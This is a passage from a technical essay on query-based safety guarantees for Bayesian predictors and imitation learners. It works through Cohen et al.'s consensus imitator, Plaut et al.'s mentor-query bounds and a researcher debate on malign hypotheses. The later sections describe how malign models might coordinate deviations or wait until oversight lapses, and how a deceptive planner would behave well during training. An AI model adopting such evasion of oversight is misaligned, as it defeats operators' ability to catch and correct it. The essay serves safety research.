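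Just before T, the true hypothesis has about 0.1% of the weight, which is enough to be on a list with a 0.01% threshold. At T it disagrees with its rival, so the predictor asks for help even though the rival has far more weight. The operator shuts the line down, which refutes the rival. If one hypothesis on the list is always right and isn't malign, the others can only agree with it or block the output by disagreeing, even if 99 of the 100 hypotheses on the list are malign.

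Sometimes the check works before the true hypothesis is on the list. In the earlier mixture with 100 rivals, each rival had 99.9% of the weight left over by the ones before it. With a 0.01% threshold, the list at first contains only the first two rivals. They disagree at the first picked step, where the first rival is wrong and the second is right, so the predictor asks. The answer removes the first rival, and the third joins the list in time for the second picked step. The predictor asks 100 times and makes no mistakes. But if the first two rivals were wrong in the same way at the same step, they would agree, so the predictor would not ask and the line would keep running. Whether asking is practical also depends on how the number of queries grows with the number of rivals.

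### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an imitator with proofs. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, which suits a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. Here nothing ever restarts. The imitator begins with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight, and does the following at every step:

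1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps on which the demonstrator chose the act.
2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each act, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that act, and performs the act itself with that probability.
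4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, written θ, it makes a query and lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose that α is 0.01 and four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.095 and 0.005. The first three are in the top set, but the fourth is excluded because it has only 0.5% of the combined weight, which is below the 1% threshold. A small enough α would include it and make the imitator more cautious. The top set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth-ranked model has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

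Now suppose that the top set contains two models of a noisy operator. Under the true model, the operator shuts the line down with probability 0.9 and lets it run with probability 0.1. Under the other model, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator shuts the line down itself with probability 0.2, lets it run with probability 0.1, and queries the operator with probability 0.7. The operator lets the line run after a tenth of those queries, so the total probability that it keeps running is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. The operator alone would have let it run with probability 0.1, and a mixture that gave the wrong model nearly all the weight would have let it run with probability of about 0.8.

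The 0.17 is 1 + θ times the operator's own 0.1, and this is the most it can be. As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability for an act can't exceed the true one, written μ(a), and a query adds at most θ·μ(a). So at every step

imitator's probability of act a ≤ (1 + θ) · μ(a).

Cohen and colleagues can use this upper limit to bound the reverse KL divergence, which the proof of the bound on total error couldn't do because it gave no such limit.

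### How often the truth drops out

This approach depends on the true model staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, which means the inverse of its weight rises above 1/α. On average, this inverse never rises. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, the truth starts with weight 0.2, so the inverse is 5. If a 1 comes, which happens with probability 0.9, the inverse falls to 3.22. If a 0 comes, it jumps to 21. The average is 0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21 = 5, which equals the starting value. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and never rises on average has at most a (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α.

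With w = 0.001, α = 0.00001 and two possible acts, the true model has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the top set. While it stays there, the imitator never opens the valve onto the walkway, because the true model gives that act a probability of zero, so the lowest probability in the top set is also zero. The operator doesn't open it after a query either. The chance that the valve ever opens is therefore at most 1%, however long the run. For an imitator that draws its acts from the full mixture, the bound on total error with the same w allows a chance as high as 99.9%.

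That is a large improvement for acts that the operator would never perform, and it does not depend on any of the weaker theorems below. Lowering the 1% to one in a million would require an α of one billionth.

### Bounds too weak to use

An imitator that always made a query would satisfy Theorem 2 perfectly, so Cohen and colleagues also need to show that the queries become rare. Their Theorem 1 is

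expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible acts. The cube has a simple origin. Models that disagree make errors, and the proof first bounds the sum of the squared disagreements over the steps on which the imitator sees the demonstrator act. It sees this only with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

The sum of the cubes can be finite even if the number of queries is infinite. If θ at step n were one over the square root of n, its cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all steps, but the imitator would make about 63,000 queries in the first billion steps and would never stop querying.

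With the same w and α, and two acts, the right-hand side is

2 × 10¹⁵ × 24,012 = 4.8 × 10¹⁹.

Since θ³ is never more than one, the theorem permits a query at every step for the first 4.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. At one step a second, that is 1.5 trillion years. Lowering α to one billionth would make this period a trillion times longer.

Theorem 5 covers events that the demonstrator could cause but probably wouldn't. Let b be the probability of such an event over t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let P be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the truth always in the top set. The proof shows that

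P · exp(−(t²·s/P)^(1/3)) ≤ b,

where s is the bound from Theorem 1, and the theorem solves this for an upper limit on P. Both the environment and the demonstrator must be "fair", which means that they respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier acts. As b shrinks towards zero, so does the limit on P.

The limit shrinks extremely slowly as b falls. It rules something out only when it is below one, which requires b to be less than exp(−(t²·s)^(1/3)). For a single step and s = 4.8 × 10¹⁹, this threshold is e^(−3.6 million), or about one in 10 to the power of 1.6 million. For longer runs, the event must be even rarer.

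For short runs, the inequality for single acts gives a much tighter bound. The factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so over t steps an event is at most 2ᵗ times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance over 20 steps under the demonstrator, it has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance under the imitator. For every run shorter than about 10²⁰ steps, this bound constrains some events that are too likely for Theorem 5 to constrain, but after 30 steps neither constrains a one-in-a-billion event.

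We would like to use the actual product of the factors 1 + θ, which is close to one when queries are rare. If the θs along every possible history added up to at most 0.5, no event could become more than 1.65 times as likely. But Theorem 1 limits the queries only on average, and a rare disaster might happen on exactly those histories where the models keep disagreeing. Cohen and colleagues identify this as the obstacle in their proof.

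They call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved. In the discussion under Cohen's post announcing the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the method could keep the probability of catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's. Cohen thought it could but had no proof. He was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

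### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues' one experiment supports him, at least for an easy list of models. An agent at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. There are twelve of these probabilities, one for each client and feature, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits once the recommendations favour some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1. A client who always demands a star therefore quits after a single recommendation without one.

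The imitator used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator made an average of 487 queries, with a spread of 53, or one query for every 25 recommendations. No client quit in any run. If all models start with equal weight, the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The rule was still cautious a thousand steps into one of the runs. For one combination of the second client's features, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used 0.11.

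In this experiment, a model with a wrong probability for some client is wrong whenever that client asks for a restaurant, so the data count against it from the start. The list contains no rival that matches the agent for 30,000 steps and then deviates, which is the kind that causes the problem at 95 bar. The experiment therefore shows that queries can become rare quickly when the rivals' errors show up early, but it doesn't test the imitator against rivals whose errors show up late.

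### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) changes the objective from a sum of payoffs to a product. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent tries to maximise this product. One payoff of zero barely changes a sum of a billion payoffs, but it reduces the product to zero.

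Small risks also add up over many steps. If each of a billion steps independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the average payoff per step is nearly perfect, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is only about 37%.

The agent can consult a mentor, who then shows what they would do. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. Both regret and the fraction of steps with queries must approach zero as the number of steps T grows. In the ICML version (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two products, so an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has infinite regret rather than at most 1.

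The agent decides when to ask by assuming local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there. The difference in payoff between the two actions is at most L times the distance between the situations.

Even with this assumption, any agent whose queries become a vanishing share of its steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some cases where the mentor is perfectly safe. The construction divides the range of situations into many small sections and chooses independently in each which of two acts is safe, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10 million sections, a billion steps, 100,000 queries and L = 1. At least 99% of the sections never contain a query, and in those the agent can only guess. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most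 one in 20 million, but the agent makes about 500 million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million. The agent fails because these tiny risks add up, even though none of its predictions is pivotal.

The positive result needs a restriction on what the mentor might do. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when nothing catastrophic can happen. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that come from distributions not too concentrated on any small region. (Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of acts the class can fit.)

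The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learning method called Hedge, which keeps a weight on each policy and lowers it when the policy predicts wrongly on a queried step. The agent follows a policy drawn according to these weights and makes some queries at random to get data for learning. In the second part, the agent also asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier queried situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take.

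Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a billion steps and situations described by a single number, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, each with a loss of at most L millionths. With L = 1, the total loss is at most about 0.001. Local generalization guarantees that the agent acts alone only where a mistake causes little loss, so it doesn't make the highest-stakes decisions alone. This answers the earlier objection that a small number of errors might all fall on those decisions.

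The guarantee weakens quickly as situations need more numbers to describe them. If n is that number, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with queries like T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a billion steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Regret | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 61% |
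| 100 | 0.90 | 95% |

A plant with ten gauges is already in the third row, and halving its regret would take about two million times as many steps.

Local generalization is also a strong assumption about the plant. If carrying on is safe at 94.9 bar and certain to cause an explosion at 95, the payoff falls by one within a tenth of a bar. L is then at least 10 per bar, and regret grows in proportion to L. Plaut and colleagues expect that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, any mistake might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, and they prove that this is impossible even for some classes that are otherwise easy to learn.

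The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, also requires the agent to do something useful. It gives the example of an agent with two untried acts, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Trying one to find out which is which risks getting stuck with the low reward, but the agent can find out safely with a single query. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent that asks for help can earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, even if some mistakes are permanent. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that the agent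 could eventually ask about every one.

### If the truth is not on the list

All of these proofs assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but leave the question to later work.

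Demski thinks the consensus algorithm needs something stronger, because the good hypothesis must never leave the top set. He supposes, conservatively, that a person's behaviour depends on 100 neurons with ten configurations each. One would then need 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to be sure of including an exact copy. Any shorter list contains only partial models, and some of those will predict well by luck. Suppose a benign model accurately predicts how the plant operator treats a noisy pump, while a malign one accurately predicts how the operator behaves on night shifts. If the benign model loses 17 bits more than the malign one over a month of night shifts, its weight falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of the other's. With α = 0.00001, it leaves the top set. If only malign models remain, they can agree on a disastrous prediction, and the algorithm won't ask for help.

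Cohen answers that for every malign model with a lucky piece of knowledge, there should be a benign one with the same knowledge. The outcome then depends on the relative weight of the two kinds, as it did when the true model was on the list. This is plausible if the system searches through all reasonable models, but Cohen admits that a more efficient search might find the malign model and miss the benign one.

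*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relaxes the assumption by requiring only that at least s of the k models be safe, even if nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give to this output, divided by the average over all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains. It never accepts an output that at least s models give zero probability. More generally, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over s safe models, so each attempt is at most as risky as those models are on average. If they produce something harmful once in a million outputs, ten attempts carry a risk of at most one in 100,000.

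This removes the need for a correct model, but there still have to be enough safe ones. Models with similar training may well share their mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) gives some evidence of this from language models that discuss medical questions over multiple rounds until they agree. It measures how well the strength of their final agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the MedQA question set, the strength of agreement scored 0.512. A measure that also used the record of how the agreement had formed, such as which models had disagreed and for how long, scored 0.696. So agreement among models can be almost useless for telling whether an answer is right, and even the better measure would be a weak basis for running a plant.

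### How long the list has to be

Setting α requires an estimate of w. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they can't give general guidance on estimating w because w depends entirely on the prior. If the designers set α above w, Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. If they set α far below w, the imitator may keep querying for much longer than necessary.

If the true model's prior weight w is below 2 to the minus 10¹⁴, as Christiano guesses for a person, no usable α is small enough. The standard reply is to let the demonstrator act for a while and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the weight at each step is on models that get that step wrong, the true model's weight doubles each time, and 10¹⁴ doublings are enough. But this doesn't work if the other models each disagree with the true one at only one step, because each observation then removes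 only one of them.

A long list also takes a lot of compute. Demski considers applying the consensus algorithm to neural networks by training the same kind of network many times and requiring the results to agree. If each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe network, he estimates that about ten runs would give a high chance of at least one, but the chance is only 65%, and a 99% chance takes 44 runs. If only one run in 10,000 is safe, a 99% chance takes about 46,000. These figures are correct only if the runs succeed or fail independently, and Demski thinks they almost certainly don't. If a training method tends to produce a particular flaw, every run may have it.

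Cohen replies that an ideal Bayesian predictor has to compute the weights of all the hypotheses anyway, even if it then uses only the best one, so keeping the next-best ones adds little computation. Demski grants this for the ideal case. But ordinary training improves a single network and never compares it with alternatives, so a list of 100 networks takes 100 times as much computation as one.

### Whether help comes in time

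Demski's most serious objection, which he calls the likely deal-breaker, is that a malign hypothesis can still control when the system asks for help, by disagreeing at the right moment. His example is a self-driving car that asks for feedback in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. A query might also do harm less directly, since calling a person at one moment instead of another always changes something in the world.

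Cohen replies that a hypothesis that forces a query by predicting wrongly loses its weight, so it can do this only once. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and he doubts that anyone could cause a catastrophe with so short a message. He also points out that an imitator copies what the person would do when called. If the person would crash the car after taking over at the last second, an imitator trained on such takeovers would crash it without any query. He suggests that the system could give the driver a few seconds' warning before a possible query, though some of these warnings would be false alarms.

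The reply about last-second takeovers leaves much of the objection unanswered. Theorem 5's fairness condition requires the demonstrator to behave the same way whether or not the imitator has been in charge. An operator who has watched a quiet screen for six hours may not respond to 95 bar as well as one who has been running the plant all day. If the operator needs five minutes to reach the controls and the line bursts after two, asking for help has the same result as carrying on. The method suits a plant that can wait in a safe state for an answer much better than it suits a car on a motorway.

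Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano raised a related worry that many systems might stop and ask for help at the same time. If 10,000 plants run copies of the same imitator and a cold night brings all of them to an unfamiliar pressure, they need 10,000 operators within the same minute, even though ten might have been enough on every earlier day.

The owners also cannot wait for the queries to end before they send the operators home, because Theorem 1 makes queries rare in the long run but gives no date after which there will be none. Demski notes that, for a list of all programs up to a given length, the time until the last rival deviates can grow faster with that length than any computable function. Cohen considers this a small cost, since one person can be on call for many systems. Cohen may be right about the wages, but the person on call must also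 still know what to do at 95 bar after the imitator has run the plant for years.

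## How many rivals the true hypothesis has, and what refuting them costs

How often the person on call gets a query from the plant depends on how many rivals the predictor has to refute and how many each answer removes. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If each answer removes half the remaining weight, the number of queries grows with log(1/w), as the bound on total error does. If each answer removes a single rival, the number grows with 1/w. When w is one in a million, the first case takes 20 queries and the second takes up to a million. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* in 2021, Christiano, Cohen, Hubinger and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, argued about which case to expect.

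### Eight hypotheses and eight decisions

Christiano started with a case in which the person is deterministic, so there is no noise. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses make the same disastrous prediction. On each of the other decisions, only one false hypothesis is wrong.

Suppose there are N = 8 hypotheses, A to H, with equal weights. On every decision, one hypothesis predicts that the plant operator will shut the line down, and the others predict that the operator will carry on. Suppose E is true and the fifth decision is the disastrous one. The table shows the results for an ordinary mixture predictor that sees what the operator does each time.

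| Decision | Hypotheses left | Which one predicts a shutdown | What the operator does | Mixture's probability for that act | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A | carries on | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 7 | B | carries on | 6/7 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6 | C | carries on | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 5 | D | carries on | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4 | E | shuts down | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 6 to 8 | 1 | none | carries on | 1 | 0 |

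The losses add up to 3 bits, which is log₂ 8, exactly the error budget. The mixture guesses right on seven of the eight decisions, and its one wrong guess loses the plant. With a million hypotheses, the total would be 20 bits, and the mixture would still make at most one wrong guess.

A predictor that queries whenever its hypotheses disagree makes five queries here and no mistakes. Averaged over the eight possible positions of the disastrous decision, it makes 4.4 queries, and it never makes more than seven. No safe rule can do better, because until the disastrous decision has passed, the one hypothesis that disagrees might be true. With a million hypotheses, the average is about half a million queries.

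In Christiano's account, the predictor queries on all N decisions. Cohen pointed out that the answers rule out some false hypotheses, but agreed that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than 1/w. The bound that Cohen and colleagues proved grows faster, with the fourth power of 1/w, because the threshold α has to be smaller than w.

### Being right and knowing it

Learning theorists had already found the same gap. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes the halving algorithm, which always answers and has the same logarithmic limit on mistakes as an equally weighted mixture. At the opposite extreme, a learner in the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework may say "don't know" but must never be wrong. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a search for the one positive case among 2ⁿ possibilities. In the worst case, a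 KWIK learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can be sure, while a learner that always answers "negative" makes one mistake.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the cases between these extremes, where a learner may make a few mistakes in exchange for fewer "don't knows". In Christiano's case, allowing a single mistake removes the need for any queries, but that mistake is the catastrophe the queries are meant to prevent.

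Whether to ask at every disagreement depends on how much a query and a disaster cost. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries infinite loss and a "don't know" carries finite loss. Suppose instead that a query costs $10 and the disaster costs $50 million. Asking at every disagreement then costs about $5 for each hypothesis on the list, so it is cheaper than never asking only if there are fewer than 10 million hypotheses.

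Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, show that the gap also appears with noisy sources. Because the error at a given step depends on the unknown truth, they have the predictor compute an upper limit on it instead. For K equally weighted models, the predictor keeps every model that the data haven't made implausible, and the limit is the largest squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's next prediction and any of theirs. If this limit exceeds a chosen tolerance, the predictor says "don't know". Ignoring a constant, the number of times it does so is at most

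(K / tolerance) · ln(K / chance of failure).

With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to 115,000 queries, although the total error is at most 6.9 nats. That tolerance is too loose for a plant, because it lets the predictor give a 10% probability to an act the operator never performs. Tightening it to one in a million raises the count to 11.5 billion queries, which would take 365 years at one a second.

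Lattimore and colleagues add that predictors reach this worst case only when a single model differs from the mixture at each step, as in Christiano's example. For coins with a fixed bias, their limits are about as good as ordinary confidence intervals.

### When the easy refutations run out

Cohen thought it "pretty preposterous" that a real list would look like Christiano's. He expected that if a predictor's first observation were the paragraph he was typing, at least half of the models that outweigh the true model would have predicted something else. As long as that continues, the true model's weight recovers quickly, even from a tiny prior.

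He acknowledged that this phase might end. The remaining models would then all be able to predict correctly, and would err on purpose, each at its own moment. By then the weight of the truth would be roughly its prior weight divided by that of the malign hypotheses, which is far larger than 2^(-10¹⁴). So he expected the number of queries to grow with log(1/w) plus a term proportional to the ratio of malign weight to true weight, which didn't seem very bad to him.

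Christiano replied that the quick phase must end if there are any malign hypotheses, and that if safety depends on this picture, somebody should turn it into a theorem. Cohen agreed, but worried that in formalizing it he might just "write out in math what I said in English" and call it an assumption.

### Kosoy's margin

Kosoy then sketched an algorithm with the count that Cohen had hoped for. There are two possible acts, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. She assumes that

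- the true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ, so the predictor can discard everything lighter at the start
- the malign hypotheses together have prior weight of at most ε
- a predictor that used any part of the list without malign hypotheses would be safe
- asking the person instead of acting never makes a safe situation unsafe.

At each decision, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total weight of those that predict 1. The predictor outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 if either condition holds with 0 and 1 swapped, and otherwise it asks.

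Suppose p₀ is ahead by more than ε. Deleting every malign hypothesis would take at most ε from p₀, so 0 would still be ahead. The predictor therefore gives the same answer it would give using only the benign hypotheses, and that answer is safe by assumption.

The number of queries follows from the same margin. When the predictor asks, the two sides differ by at most ε, so if S is the total surviving weight, the heavier side holds at most (S + ε)/2. The answer refutes one side completely. Even if the heavier side survives,

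new S − ε ≤ (old S − ε) / 2.

The excess over ε at least halves with each query, so after log₂(1/ε) queries the surviving weight is at most 2ε. Every hypothesis on the list weighs at least δ, which leaves at most 2ε/δ of them. From then on each query removes at least one, because the predictor asks only when both sides have support. The total is therefore about

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For the 1,000-bit source, δ is 2 to the minus 1,000. If the malign hypotheses together weigh 1,024 times as much as the truth, ε is 2 to the minus 990, and the predictor makes at most 990 + 2,048 = 3,038 queries. A count that grew with 1/w would be around 10³⁰¹. In the example with eight hypotheses, the seven false ones hold all the weight that the truth doesn't, so ε/δ is 7, and the predictor makes a query at every disagreement, as before. The algorithm helps only when malign hypotheses are a small part of the list.

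Kosoy wanted a formal justification for assuming that benign hypotheses are safe, and the plant example shows why one is needed. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.0001, the malign hypotheses 0.001, and a benign shortcut, which omits the shutdown, 0.1. At 95 bar the shortcut outweighs the truth by far more than ε, so the predictor makes no query and the line keeps running. To prevent this, ε would have to cover every rival that might be wrong on a pivotal decision, whatever the reason, which would raise ε/δ from 10 to about 1,000. Kosoy also pointed out that a series of acts can be dangerous even if each comes from a harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many extra bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

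Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of queries for a Bayesian predictor and a deterministic person. With a noisy person, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one plain error. For that case he expected the number of queries to grow with (ε/δ)², which is about a million when the ratio is 1,024, but he gave no derivation. Cohen was a little wary of the step from certain to noisy predictions, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum. A proof of the squared form, or a noisy example that needs more queries, would settle the question, which looks like the most tractable of those left open in the exchange.

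### How much heavier the malign hypotheses might be

Christiano gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At one query a second, that many queries would take about 4 × 10²² years. He reasoned that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one. A hundred bits is one part in ten billion of such a model, and he found it more surprising that the two lengths would be so close.

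Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than the malign one. To keep its weight, a malign model has to predict what the person would really do and also compute when and how to deviate. The part that makes the true prediction should therefore be simpler, as a model on its own, than the whole.

But a part of a program can be longer than the program. For example, a 10-megabyte file can unpack itself into a 50-megabyte program and run it. Christiano describes a model that runs some program X, treats the output as a second program, and runs that. Because people are compressible, a model of this form would be shorter than a direct simulation of a person. In the malign case, X might be a simple universe whose inhabitants work out a good model of the operator.

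In the same thread, Hubinger made a related point about trained networks by comparing two planners that differ only in their goals. The aligned one has to store a description of everything its developers want, which may be long. The deceptive one can have almost any goal, however short, because it can work out what its developers want while it runs and will behave well during training anyway.

Cohen could naturally answer that an honest program could use whatever reasoning the agents use to compress the person, without including the agents. Christiano said that the whole argument depends on this step. If it always works, nobody needs queries, because the simplest model that fits is already safe. Cohen replied that he mainly expected this to be true, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. Christiano thought this expectation was clearly wrong in the limit, where simple agents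 take over simple physics, and probably wrong for smaller models too, though he wanted someone to examine that case more seriously.

Cohen also made a regress argument. If some malign model usually beats the true hypothesis, then data generated by that model should favour another malign model over it, and so on forever. Christiano answered that the first malign model wins by replacing a poor prior with a better one, and there is no reason this should work a second time. That seems to answer the regress, but it assumes that the agents would find a better prior, which is close to what Cohen doubted.

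Kosoy first argued that a large ratio would make the problem moot. She reasoned that malign hypotheses could be much shorter than the true one only if they explained our world much better, and that we would then almost certainly be living in one of their simulations. She later withdrew this argument because a malign hypothesis can be shorter without explaining physics any better. It can save bits on the "bridge rules", which specify where in the world the predictor's data come from, because it explains why the predictor is at a point worth attacking.

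Kosoy proposed a different prior, which draws the physics from Solomonoff's prior and then passes the output through a randomly wired machine. The machine's number of states comes from a distribution that makes very large machines fairly likely. Every hypothesis then has a large allowance for its bridge rules, so a malign one gains little by shortening them. Christiano had tried something similar and got stuck on giant universes that run every possible computation, where the bridge rules only have to pick out the right one. Kosoy calculated that picking it out takes more bits than writing the program down directly. Christiano was still scared of the approach, because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because agents who evolved in universes that fit a flawed prior would tend to share the flaw.

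Two kinds of result would help settle this dispute, but nobody has either. The first is a general method for turning any malign program into one that predicts the person correctly to the end, by adding at most c bits. If c = 10, no single malign hypothesis could have more than about 1,000 times the weight of the true one, although together they might still have more. The second is a short program that contains agents and predicts human data well. The ratio of malign to true weight can't be measured directly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program of either kind.

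The ratio affects the amount of computation as well as the number of queries. Christiano noted that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough of them to include the true one could multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that a malign model already represents both the true answer and the false one it would give, so an equally efficient algorithm should be able to use the same information to abstain. Hubinger doubted that ordinary training would find that algorithm, because he expected it to be much more complex than one that pursues some arbitrary goal. Kosoy proposed training a predictor on artificial sequences, with a reward of zero for querying. If such a predictor worked and was as accurate as ordinary ones, it would be good evidence for her side.

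### Whether rivals would deviate together

Malign models that far outweigh the truth don't necessarily take many queries to refute. Cohen observed that a single query refutes one malign model even if it has a billion times the truth's weight. Christiano answered that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign models that are also shorter, since one can add spare bits to the first. Cohen accepted this. But if the spare bits do nothing, all those copies deviate at the same step, and one query refutes them all. The copies increase the number of queries only if the spare bits change when they deviate.

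The number of queries needed to refute the rivals also depends on when they deviate. A million rivals that deviate at a million different steps require a million queries, but if all their deviations fall on the same 100 pivotal steps, 100 queries are enough. Cohen expected them to cluster, because some moments are much better for deviating than others. Spreading out would help malign models as a group by wearing down the operator's willingness to answer, but a model that deviated early would be refuted and gain nothing itself.

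Christiano thought that competent models would avoid moments when many others would also deviate. If a deviation at the best moment has a 99.99% chance of triggering a query, a model does better to choose a less crowded moment where it might succeed. He argued that if the operator will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign models, the operator should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. Otherwise, some model could have chosen a better moment.

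Cohen replied that the models commit to their deviations and the predictor queries whenever one with enough weight disagrees, rather than choosing its queries in advance. As long as the truth stays in the top set, a model with enough weight can't deviate without triggering a query. A malign model could only hope that others would deviate first, and that after the billionth query the operators would lose patience and quietly raise α. Cohen couldn't see which model would volunteer to go first. He also cared about the long-run share of steps with a query, so a delayed deviation could still count as a success for him.

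If he's right that no deviation can succeed, though, a malign model has little reason to deviate at one moment rather than another, and the argument for clustering is much weaker. The models' behavior would then depend on what they expect impatient operators to do. A proper game-theoretic model might settle this, but it would have to specify when the operators give up, which neither of them did.

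Hubinger asked why the models shouldn't solve the problem by coordinating. Cohen answered that they never interact and each acts only once. He argued that a model that defected would benefit from the others' cooperation as much as the cooperating models do, and that such defectors certainly exist, since we can write them down. Hubinger replied that we can also write down models that cooperate. In his example, a group of malign models with more prior weight than the true model imitates it perfectly until the predictor stops consulting it, and then they all deviate at the same time.

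Cohen said that if α is low enough, the malign models never reach a point where they can deviate together without triggering a query, and that if α is too high, they reach it soon. He is right that waiting doesn't help them, since models that match the truth never gain weight on it. Suppose the malign models start with a million times the weight of the true model, and the data then refute every other model. The true model is left with about a millionth of the total weight. If α is 0.00001, the true model is outside the top set, and the malign models can deviate together without triggering a query. If α is 0.0000001, the true model is inside, and a joint deviation triggers one query that refutes all the malign models. Hubinger's case therefore depends on whether the designers have set α below the ratio of true to malign weight, which they would have to do without knowing that ratio.

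Another commenter, Ofer, added that the models might not need to coordinate if they partly share goals. One might volunteer because it would rather another malign model take control than have a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen granted that some would reason this way, but expected such models to have much less weight, because a world run by one random malign model probably contains little that another would value.

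## What happens when predictions are acted on or optimised against

All of these counts assume that the predictor eventually receives the operator's true act. The proof of the bound on total error assumes this too, because it describes a predictor that watches somebody else run the plant. The danger comes when somebody uses the predictor, which changes the data it receives and may change the events it predicts. Another system may also search for harmful acts to which the predictor gives too much probability.

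### An imitator at the controls

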